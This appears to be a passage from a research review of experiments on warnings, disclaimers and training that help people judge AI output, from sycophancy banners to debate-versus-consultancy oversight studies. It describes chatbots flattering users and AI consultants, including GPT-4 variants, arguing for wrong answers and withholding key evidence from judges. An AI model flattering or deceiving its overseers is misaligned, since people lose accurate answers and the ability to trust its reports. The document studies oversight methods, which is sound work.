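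Both banners, though, said only that the chatbot "may" agree with users when they were wrong, although it had instructions to take their side whatever they had done. A specific warning that disclosed those instructions would have been harder for users to dismiss as not applying to them. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a specific warning added little, but people could easily see which side that chatbot was on. A flattering chatbot's bias is harder to see, because people can mistake agreement with their own opinion for good judgement. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, informed users avoided most false certainty, but they knew exactly how the chatbot chose its flattery.

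Flattery might also keep influencing people's behaviour after they recognise it as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, a 2010 marketing research paper by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, as evidence that it can. If flattery from chatbots has the same effect, people could report less trust in the chatbot and still feel that they had done nothing wrong. The banner results fit this explanation, but they fit the explanation based on the missing point of view equally well. An experiment would have to vary the praise and the information independently to separate the two.

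Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could backfire by making people feel they understand the system, which might then lead them to rely on it more. Their results show little sign of this, since people trusted the chatbot less under the flattery and harm banners and did not become more confident that they were right.

The same pattern may hold in politics. In *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), Marvel and Ju tested warning labels in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot caused. Orchinik and Rand's warnings did reduce the influence of political chatbots, but those chatbots mostly argued against people's opinions. A warned person who defends her opinion resists an opponent but not a flatterer, which could explain the different results. However, the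 studies also differed in what they measured. Orchinik and Rand measured changes of opinion, while Marvel and Ju measured excessive confidence in opinions people already held.

### Teaching people to ask for criticism

If people lack contrary evidence, a warning might help more by changing what they ask a chatbot than by changing how much they believe it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried this with 60 people who had little experience with chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and submitted a final ranking. They did this for two emergencies before a lesson and two after it.

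Everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy, so there was no unwarned group. A second video then taught 28 people general skills for writing clear requests. The other 32 learned more about noticing agreement and bias, and were taught five techniques against sycophancy, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the request, asking for criticism and demanding evidence.

The experiment showed that a chatbot can repeat people's mistakes back to them. On average, people's first rankings included 2.2 items that the experts had left out of their top six. Each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the chatbot's recommendations. People's final rankings were worse when the chatbot repeated more of their errors.

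The lesson on sycophancy did not improve people's final rankings compared with the general lesson, and the chatbot repeated as large a share of their wrong items as before. However, the chatbot became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. The odds of this were about three-quarters lower than with the general lesson (95% interval 27% to 91%).

The improvement that Koyuturk and colleagues report in the chatbot's advice is modest. A wrong item moved from third place to fifth, which did not help people decide. Part of the change may be due to chance. On a related measure, the chatbot's ordering of the shared wrong items, copying was closer at the start in the group that learned about sycophancy than in the other group, and unusually high values tend to fall when measured again. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a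 worthwhile gain in accuracy.

It is not clear how many people used the techniques. Someone who asks for criticism but includes her own ranking in the request still gives the chatbot her errors to copy. Koyuturk and colleagues suspect that some of the copying comes from language models' tendency to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, rather than from flattery. A user can avoid this by asking for the chatbot's ranking before she reveals her own, which doesn't require her to judge whether a reply is flattering her.

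## Experiments that warn people about factual errors

The experiments on flattery could not show whether warned people judged better or just trusted less, because nobody can mark a person's view of a family quarrel as right or wrong. When questions have correct answers, researchers can measure how often people accept an AI's right answers and its wrong ones. They can then tell whether a warning helped people distinguish the two or just made them accept fewer answers of both kinds.

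### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) asked 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help. All read a short introduction to the chatbot. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how it works, how to write clear requests and what it gets wrong, with screenshots of real errors. They spent about four minutes on the whole text.

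Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students decided whether to use it, and those who declined solved the puzzle themselves.

| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | 55.9% | 80.9% |
| With the lesson | 48.7% | 63.2% |

The fall in the first column could easily be chance. Its reported p-value of 0.24 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.47. The fall in the second column was significant (p = 0.025, two-sided). The formulas for discrimination and threshold separate the two possible effects of the lesson:

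1. Without the lesson, the hit rate H is 80.9%, so z(H) = 0.874. The false positive rate F is 55.9%, so z(F) = 0.148.
2. Discrimination is d′ = 0.874 − 0.148 = 0.73, and the threshold is c = −½ (0.874 + 0.148) = −0.51. The negative sign means that these students leaned towards accepting.
3. With the lesson, z(63.2%) = 0.336 and z(48.7%) = −0.033.
4. Discrimination is then d′ = 0.336 + 0.033 = 0.37, and the threshold is c = −½ (0.336 − 0.033) = −0.15.

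The lesson made students stricter. Their discrimination fell by half, and their share of correct decisions dropped from 62.5% to 57.2%. With so few students, the size of the fall in discrimination is very uncertain, but nothing suggests an improvement.

The simplest explanation seems to me to be that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because a general aversion should have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions too. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall by 7 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from a fall of 18 points.

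When the students rejected a wrong ChatGPT solution, they solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing among the four options. The lesson did not make them take longer to decide. Most of its tips, such as rephrasing the question or looking for other sources, were of little use with a fixed screenshot.

The design may have exaggerated how often students rejected correct answers. Students had to accept or decline ChatGPT's answer before they could work on a puzzle, and if they declined, that answer was left off the list of options. A student who wanted to solve the puzzle first and compare answers afterwards would therefore count as having rejected good advice whenever ChatGPT was right. The lesson may have encouraged some students to work this way, because it ended by reminding them that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking".

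Students who had read the lesson did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others. They may already have known about these limitations. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans and found high awareness that AI makes mistakes. A general warning gives such people no new information, so its main use would be to remind them at the right moment.

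### One sentence beside the answer

A reminder did help in a much larger experiment. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 Americans 18 everyday questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, and the researchers had instructed the model to invent a subtle falsehood in six others and a blatant one in the remaining six. In one case it changed "white" to "pale violet hue" for the subtle version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" for the blatant one.

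Half of the participants saw a tag with every answer, which said that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Type of answer | Average rating without the tag | Average rating with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

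The tag lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but not of genuine answers. People without the tag identified 25% of the subtle false answers and 48% of the blatant ones as inaccurate, and the tag raised these shares to 32% and 57%. "Unsure" responses counted as misses, so the share of false answers that people missed overstates the share they believed.

The tag appeared with every answer, so it could not have shown people which ones were false. It must have led them to read more carefully or to make more use of what they already knew. They probably had room to do so, since their pay did not depend on how accurate their ratings were. Everyone had also been warned beforehand, more mildly, that the texts came from a machine and might contain inventions, so the tag's effect was in addition to any effect of that warning.

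The tag lowered ratings of subtly false answers more than ratings of genuine ones, which a warning must do to improve the comparisons used in training. The average gap between the two grew from 0.69 points to 0.87. Participants could also click "like" or "dislike", as ChatGPT's users can, and the tag made them dislike more of the false answers but no more of the genuine ones. It did not significantly change how many answers they liked. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the subtly false answers. The model had not been trained to make human raters accept these particular fabrications, unlike the models that Wen and colleagues studied.

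#### A disclaimer below an argument

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer on advice that included an argument for its answer. This test is closer to persuasion, because explanations can themselves persuade people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid people for each correct judgement of an AI's answer, yet they judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer.

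The 400 participants in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had generated arguments for both right and wrong LSAT answers and chose between them at random. About 100 people saw the plain advice, and each of the other three groups saw a different modification:

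- A disclaimer at the end began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been less certain of when it wrote them.
- An indirect version made the argument without stating the answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it contradicted their first answer.

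| Form of advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 52% |
| Indirect | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and indirect advice reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but people also accepted fewer right answers, though these drops were not statistically significant. With the disclaimer, people rejected more wrong answers (p = 0.05) and seemed to accept slightly more right ones, though the second change could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The disclaimer also significantly raised the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong answers, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

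It was the only significant increase in the ratio among twelve comparisons. Each of the three modifications was tested once on the LSAT questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of following the advice each time. A single significant result out of twelve could well be luck, especially with only two LSAT questions.

On the jars, the disclaimer mostly made people more cautious. The share who almost completely adopted the model's figure fell from 32% to 21% when it was no better than their own estimate, and from 47% to 39% when it was better. Only the first change was significant. The disclaimer worked better on the LSAT, possibly because someone who doubts an argument about a logic question can reread the question, while a photograph doesn't show the beans in the middle of the jar. However, people spent little extra time on advice that carried a disclaimer, so there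 is no direct sign that they checked it more thoroughly.

### Wrong advice on an easy task

A warning should do the least harm when people can judge the answer themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. They only had to decide whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones, and they had practised this beforehand. A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all of which had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

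The first experiment randomly varied what 175 students were told about the AI. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples that it got wrong. The rate was 20% among students who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% among those who read that 20% were wrong. These descriptions are equivalent, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Only the students who read that 20% were wrong clearly did better than the uninformed students, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more.

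The warning did little harm to accuracy when the AI was right. On equally difficult samples of this kind, with 60% dark cells, students in all three groups classified between 93% and 95% correctly. They could judge the samples by eye, so they didn't need to rely on the AI.

Students given no information later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%. They still followed its wrong advice more often than any other group. Evidently, people can know roughly how often a system is wrong and still not check a particular answer.

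In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off. The third experiment added a group that never received the AI's advice. The warning again gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked alone, even though people could do the task well by themselves.

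In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) found that a longer instruction to be sceptical made almost no difference. Their 131 participants classified either geometric shapes, using rules they had to learn from examples, or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and with supposed AI advice in the second. One group read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other group read the same facts, but also that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors and that they should remain cautious.

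The cautious group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's discrimination with and without the AI. Right advice helped the cautious group slightly less than the other group. Wrong advice appeared to harm the cautious group less, but this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Self-reported trust and distrust hardly differed between the groups. Both groups knew that the AI could err, so the experiment measures the added effect of an explicit call for scepticism, which was close to zero. The advice was only a label, so sceptical participants had no reasoning to examine.

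### Training people to question an answer

Longer training can teach people what to do when they doubt an answer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail. They then practised predicting whether a request would produce a good answer, judging the answer, and revising the request or asking again.

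Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested request. Half of these requests omitted important information and usually led to vague or incomplete answers, but the pupils did not know this.

| | Without the workshop | With the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete request | 66.7% | 51.5% |
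| Used a complete request | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete request | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The first two rows concern requests rather than the chatbot's answers, but the logic is the same. Pupils who attended the workshop rejected significantly more of the poor requests but not significantly more of the good ones. Discrimination between good and poor requests was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Trained pupils also distinguished more sharply when judging the chatbot's answers to complete and incomplete requests (p = 0.012).

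Among trained pupils, those who asked more follow-up questions after an incomplete request wrote better final answers. This was not true of untrained pupils, who perhaps did not know what to ask. A pupil loses very little by asking another question, whereas a suspicious rater who can only accept or reject answers will reject some good ones.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the trained pupils might have been better at science to begin with. Clerc and colleagues also treated pupils in the same class as statistically independent, which makes the p-values look more convincing than they should.

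#### Learning the tricks of false claims

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave participants a detailed briefing on persuasion strategies. They had analysed 214,646 claims reviewed by fact-checkers and grouped the strategies into 13 types, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. The briefing explained how common each type was and which types often occurred together. Participants then practised spotting the strategies in three claims and received feedback.

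The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to receive this briefing, the briefing plus a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or no briefing. Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o.

The main outcome was the difference between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. Compared with no briefing, the briefing with the reminder widened this gap by 0.23 points, but the effect was not significant (p = 0.39). It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that people called unfamiliar, and by only 0.04 on familiar topics. The prompt to think about accuracy did not significantly widen the gap on either kind of topic.

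Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. The researchers had set in advance the largest difference they would accept, and every briefing stayed within it, which is better evidence that the briefings had little effect on this belief than a non-significant result alone. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points with the full briefing, although this analysis was exploratory. The briefing therefore does not seem to have made people more distrustful in general, but it is less certain that it made them better at judging claims.

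The result for unfamiliar claims also needs some caution. People reported their familiarity with the claims after the briefing, so the briefing might have affected what they called familiar. More people dropped out of the two groups that learned the strategies (15% against 8%), so those who remained may have been more motivated. People also seldom mentioned the strategies when explaining their ratings of false claims. Even with the full briefing, only 4.1% of explanations named one, compared with 1.3% without it.

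If the effect is real, the briefing helps in a different way from a simple reminder. It gives people clues for judging claims they know nothing about, while a reminder can only prompt them to use knowledge they already have. Those clues would lose their value if a language model trained on the approval of briefed raters learned to avoid the listed strategies.

### What extra caution costs

The table below repeats the school lesson calculation for other warnings, using their published acceptance rates. The last column shows how often the AI's answers must be right before the warning starts to reduce the number of correct decisions, assuming that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one.

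| Change | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) | Starts to do harm when the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 0.73 → 0.37 | −0.51 → −0.15 | 29% of the time |
| Highlighting, LSAT (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | 0.26 → 0.36 | −0.28 → +0.13 | 56% |
| Indirect advice, LSAT (same experiment) | 0.26 → 0.53 | −0.28 → +0.07 | 70% |
| Disclaimer, LSAT (same experiment) | 0.26 → 0.70 | −0.28 → −0.20 | Never |
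| Call for scepticism (Peters and Scharlau) | 1.17 → 1.19 | −0.49 → −0.45 | 71% |
| "20% wrong", tissue samples (Vicente and Matute) | 2.20 → 2.60 | −0.55 → −0.18 | 89% |

These are rough figures from group averages, and most of the changes in discrimination are well within the range of chance. The LSAT percentages cover only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. The tissue sample calculation uses samples the AI got right and equally difficult ones it got wrong.

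Every change moved raters' threshold towards rejection, though some only slightly. The effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was much less consistent. The lesson and the highlighting have such low break-even points that both would reduce the number of correct decisions with any reasonably accurate system. Either could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is bad enough compared with rejecting a right one. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the maths experiment, the lesson would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were at least two and a half times as bad.

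People's own ability explains part of the difference. Those who could classify the tissue samples themselves lost almost nothing by distrusting the AI, while students who could rarely solve the puzzles lost a lot. The LSAT disclaimer does not fit this pattern, because people answered only 36% of those questions correctly on their own. Either the disclaimer helped them follow the argument more critically or its apparent success was luck. An experiment with more than two questions could settle this.

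Longer training has shown no clear advantage over a brief disclaimer so far. The one-sentence tag in Nahar and colleagues' experiment lowered ratings of subtle fabrications by about 0.2 standard deviations and of blatant ones by about 0.3. The full playbook briefing widened the overall gap between true and false claims by 0.15, which was not significant. The measures differ, but nothing in these results suggests that more instruction has a much larger effect. The skills taught may matter more than the length of training, since the workshop's clearest effect was that pupils asked the chatbot another question.

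The effects of training could still last longer than those of a repeated warning. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. Participants in the tag experiment saw it 18 times in about a quarter of an hour, whereas a professional rater might see it beside thousands of answers. The workshop's effects lasted at least two days, but none of these experiments followed people for longer.

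## Experiments in which judges know the adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer

Most of the tags, lessons and disclaimers in those experiments told people that an AI makes mistakes, but not how often. In a consultancy experiment, judges can't read the source material, but they know that their one adviser, the consultant, argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is probably about as strong as a warning can be without identifying the wrong answers.

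In a debate experiment, a second adviser argues for the other answer. Debate judges know as much about their advisers' motives as judges with a single adviser do, so comparing the two designs shows how adding an opponent affects judges who are already wary.

### What the judges knew

Michael and colleagues' judges also served as advisers. In regular feedback sessions, they reviewed cases that had gone wrong and exchanged tips for both roles, which prepared them more specifically than almost any real warning would. Judges learned to push for a lot of evidence, to ask for the text around a quote, and not to trust a consultant just for being responsive. Consultants learned to seem cooperative when a judge grew suspicious, and learned that they could simply deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer.

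The researchers told judges to give the probability that each answer was the one the question's author had marked as correct. They did not tell judges to punish lies, because honest advisers sometimes misread the story too. Judges still usually voted against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

The other main experiment comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues. Its human judges had a week of training in which they answered 24 questions, half of them with a consultant, and saw the correct answer each time. AI models also served as judges, and their instructions described a game in which "a consultant argues for the correct or incorrect answer". The researchers chose not to give each human judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, because they worried that a judge who had agreed with the first few would expect the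 rest to be wrong. This precaution makes sense only if judges knew, or could work out, that consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

### Human debaters and GPT-4 as advisers

Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about science fiction stories of around 6,300 tokens. Most people given only 45 seconds with the story had answered these questions incorrectly, but everyone given unlimited time had answered correctly. The participants were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student.

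In each round, a consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of certified quotes. The judge saw these highlighted in yellow and knew that they came word for word from the story. In a debate, each adviser had half as much space. Judges could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. Their score was

S = log₂(p\*) − 0.05t

where p\* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Ignoring the small charge for continuing, a judge who gives the correct answer 99% scores −0.01, one who says 50% scores −1, and one who gives it only 1% scores −6.6. The rule rewards honesty about doubt. A judge who is really 80% sure can expect −0.72 by saying so and −1.34 by claiming to be 99% sure.

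The table shows how often judges favoured the correct answer in the 413 sessions.

| Advisers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

With human advisers, debate was better than consultancy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy several months into the project, by which time some participants had left and others had joined. When they allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

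Dishonest human consultants deceived judges in 40% of their sessions. GPT-4 deceived them in only 13%, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Judges found that when GPT-4 was lying, it often revealed the correct answer if they asked it to summarize the story or comment on the other option. When it was honest, it used only a third of its space for quotes and repeated many of them, so judges never got enough evidence to resolve their doubts.

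### AI advisers selected for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues used stronger AI advisers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, then the same model, without access to the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. A program compared every quote with the story and marked it verified or unverified. Each session lasted three rounds, with up to 300 words per round for a consultant and 150 for each debater.

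The researchers recruited 30 judges at $35 an hour and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations. All 21 played a game that trains people to state their confidence accurately. Before the main test, they had made an average of more than 100 practice judgements each. They then made 953 judgements in total on 47 questions, without learning whether they were right.

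Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 other questions, with no adviser, they were right 60% of the time, presumably because some answers sound more plausible than others. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they asked their own questions (p = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001). In the consultancy transcripts, GPT-4 Turbo had questioned the consultant. Judges who asked their own questions did not do significantly better than those who read a transcript.

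The researchers show the accuracy for honest and dishonest consultants only in graphs, but their other figures narrow it down:

1. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and at least 74% of those mistakes involved a dishonest consultant.
2. About half of the consultants were dishonest, so judges accepted at least 0.74 × 22% ÷ 0.5 = 33% of the wrong answers.
3. If every mistake involved a dishonest consultant, they accepted 22% ÷ 0.5 = 44%.
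4. The remaining mistakes were rejections of right answers, so judges accepted between 89% and 100% of those.

Judges were right in 56% to 67% of sessions with a dishonest consultant, about as often as with no adviser. Dishonest consultants mostly failed to push the judges' accuracy below chance, but the judges learned little from them.

### Judges still lean towards the adviser

The next table shows discrimination and the acceptance threshold separately. The 88% for human consultants is calculated from the published figures, assuming half the consultants were honest.

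| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | +0.24 |
| Humans (same experiment) | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 89–100% | 33–44% | 1.7 or more | −0.4 or lower |

Judges who know that consultants are right half the time should agree with them about half the time. These judges agreed with human consultants in about 64% of sessions, with GPT-4 Turbo in 61% to 72%, and with the weaker GPT-4 in about 44%. The warning was essentially the same in all three cases, so how often judges agreed seems to have depended on how well the consultant argued.

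If judges had been more suspicious of human consultants, they would have stopped leaning towards the consultants' answers, but they would not have become much more accurate. With their discrimination still at 1.43 and their threshold moved to zero, they would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, and 76% of the right answers instead of 88%. Their overall accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 76%, whereas adding an opponent raised it to 84%.

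Neither experiment had an unwarned group, and some of the wrong answers that judges rejected would not have convinced anyone. The samples are also small. If half of the 96 human consultancies were dishonest, the 40% represents about 19 of 48 sessions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to just over 50%.

### Confident mistakes

The scores in Michael and colleagues' experiment suggest that the warning did not work well even at making judges less sure of themselves, which is the least it should do in theory. Judges of human consultants scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by declaring 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for continuing explains at most about 0.2 of the difference.

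These judges were still right 74% of the time. A judge with that record who always reported 74% confidence would have scored about −0.83 before the charge, while one who always reported 95% would have scored −1.18. The judges' actual scores were closer to the second figure. A few very confident mistakes can produce such an average, so it doesn't mean that most judges were usually overconfident. But the researchers also found that judges of human consultancies were generally overconfident, while judges of human debates were underconfident except when they were more than 90% sure.

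In Khan and colleagues' experiment, too, judges' confidence matched their accuracy better in debate than in consultancy. For finished debates, discarding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Consultancy was less accurate than debate at every cut-off. A developer who kept only confident ratings would therefore gain less from consultancy, even if the judges knew the consultant might be arguing for the wrong answer.

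### What defeats a suspicious judge

Both teams read the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. Judges in consultancy made about 25 mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment and about 100 in Khan and colleagues'. One mistake could have several causes, and the two teams used somewhat different labels.

| Cause of the mistake in consultancy | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
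|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% |
| Judge went along with a dishonest consultant despite no plausible evidence | not used | 14% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | not used |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 11% |
| Honest consultant used the evidence badly | 20% | 13% |

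Greater suspicion would have raised accuracy from 78% to about 81% if it had prevented every mistake caused by excessive trust and caused no new ones. But judges also rejected right answers when honest consultants presented their evidence badly, and more suspicious judges would probably have done so more often.

The most common problem was missing evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges asked for contrary evidence and often got none. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or was honest and had none to show.

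One of Michael and colleagues' sessions illustrates this. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge insisted on certified quotes, asked what a dishonest debater would use to defend the other answer, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant agreed to each request and even mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested with weapons, but called the correct answer a "tough sell" and never quoted the line in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and wrote, "I think evidence could be being hidden here".

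In a debate on the same question, the opposing debater quoted the line about the invoice, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer. The researchers picked these sessions as illustrations, so they are not typical in every way. Suspicion kept the consultancy judge close to 50% and made the mistake less serious, but the judge could not find the missing line through suspicion alone.

Judges saw more of the story from human consultants than in debates (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), and the consultants' sessions lasted longer (4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7), so the amount of evidence was not the problem. However, the consultant alone chose which evidence the judge saw.

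The causes are probably less distinct than the labels imply. The people who assigned the labels knew the right answer, so a missing quote looked more decisive to them than it would have to the judge. A judge who sided with the consultant without seeing decisive evidence could also count as too trusting. Khan and colleagues did not let judges answer 50%, so a judge with no idea had to pick a side and would be wrong half of the time. Some of the judges who failed to find the key evidence may have been guessing.

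When Khan and colleagues pooled the votes of judges who had answered the same question, accuracy rose in both designs, by as much as ten percentage points. But each judge had seen a separately written session, and some consultants had argued for one answer and some for the other, so pooling the votes partly recreated a debate. The result therefore does not show that several judges would see through the same dishonest consultant.

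### Why persuasive skill hurts with one adviser and helps with two

Khan and colleagues also compared advisers of different skill, using several language models and varying the number of drafts from which the most persuasive was chosen. The judges were AI models, and their accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters became more persuasive.

Part of the first result is simple arithmetic. Let H be the share of right answers that a judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones. If the consultant is right half of the time,

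agreement = ½(H + F)

accuracy = ½(H + 1 − F)

Selecting the most persuasive arguments raises agreement, whether judges accept more right answers (H) or more wrong ones (F), but accuracy rises with H and falls with F. The models already argued well for right answers, so H had little room to rise and most of the gain in agreement came from F. If a consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be exactly 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also interprets the result as judges agreeing more with stronger consultants and becoming less accurate.

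The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern. When the consultants were skilled humans instead of GPT-4, H rose from 74% to 88% and F from 13% to 40%. Agreement rose from about 44% to 64%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 74%, a drop small enough to be chance.

In a debate, the judge always accepts exactly one of the two answers, so an adviser can gain only at the other's expense. What matters is whether skill helps the right side more than the wrong one. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If arguing for the right answer is worth A rating points, then in a debate between two copies of the same model

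accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

This gives 50% when A is zero and 76% when A is 200. In the tournament of 20 AI debaters, A was larger for the more persuasive debaters. One likely reason is that skilled debaters are better at finding passages that refute their opponent, and the story contains more of these for the side arguing for the right answer.

These findings may not fully apply to people, because the AI judges were much easier to mislead. With the best advisers, they were right in only 54% of consultancies, compared with 78% for human judges. The researchers made one comparison with human judges, in which two weaker models advised on 32 other questions. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in those with GPT-4 Turbo, and their accuracy depended less on whether a consultant was honest. Both differences were in the expected direction, but the questions were not the same.

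When raters judge single answers, RLHF is closer to consultancy, because training raises approval of an answer that nobody argues against. Telling the raters about this doesn't change how agreement is calculated, so a wrong answer that they newly accept would still count as much in training as a right one.

### How much depends on verified quotes

All these judges could rely on certified or verified quotes, which chatbot users often lack. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotes, a dishonest adviser could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

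A test of the value of quotes used AI judges. The judges were most accurate when advisers could only quote. Accuracy fell when advisers could also argue, because arguments helped the dishonest side more. It was also lower when advisers could argue but not quote.

They also in effect tested a warning, again with AI judges. Their early instructions explained the marks on quotes, but judges believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, explicitly telling judges not to trust unverified quotes and asking them to consider this before deciding. They tested both versions on debates altered so that one side's quotes were relabelled as unverified. The relabelling barely changed accuracy under the old instructions, but under the new ones accuracy was high when the dishonest side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest side's were.

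A specific warning changed how these judges treated evidence, probably because it referred to a mark they could see. Such a mark can also mislead, since judges followed it even when it supported the wrong side. Human judges who were warned that the consultant might be lying had no comparable mark to look for.

### A stronger adviser without a hidden text

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experiments used no hidden text or certified quotes. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody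 could learn how often a consultant misleads.

People were right 51.3% of the time before questioning a consultant for three rounds and 48.8% of the time afterward. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward, a significant improvement (p = 0.028).

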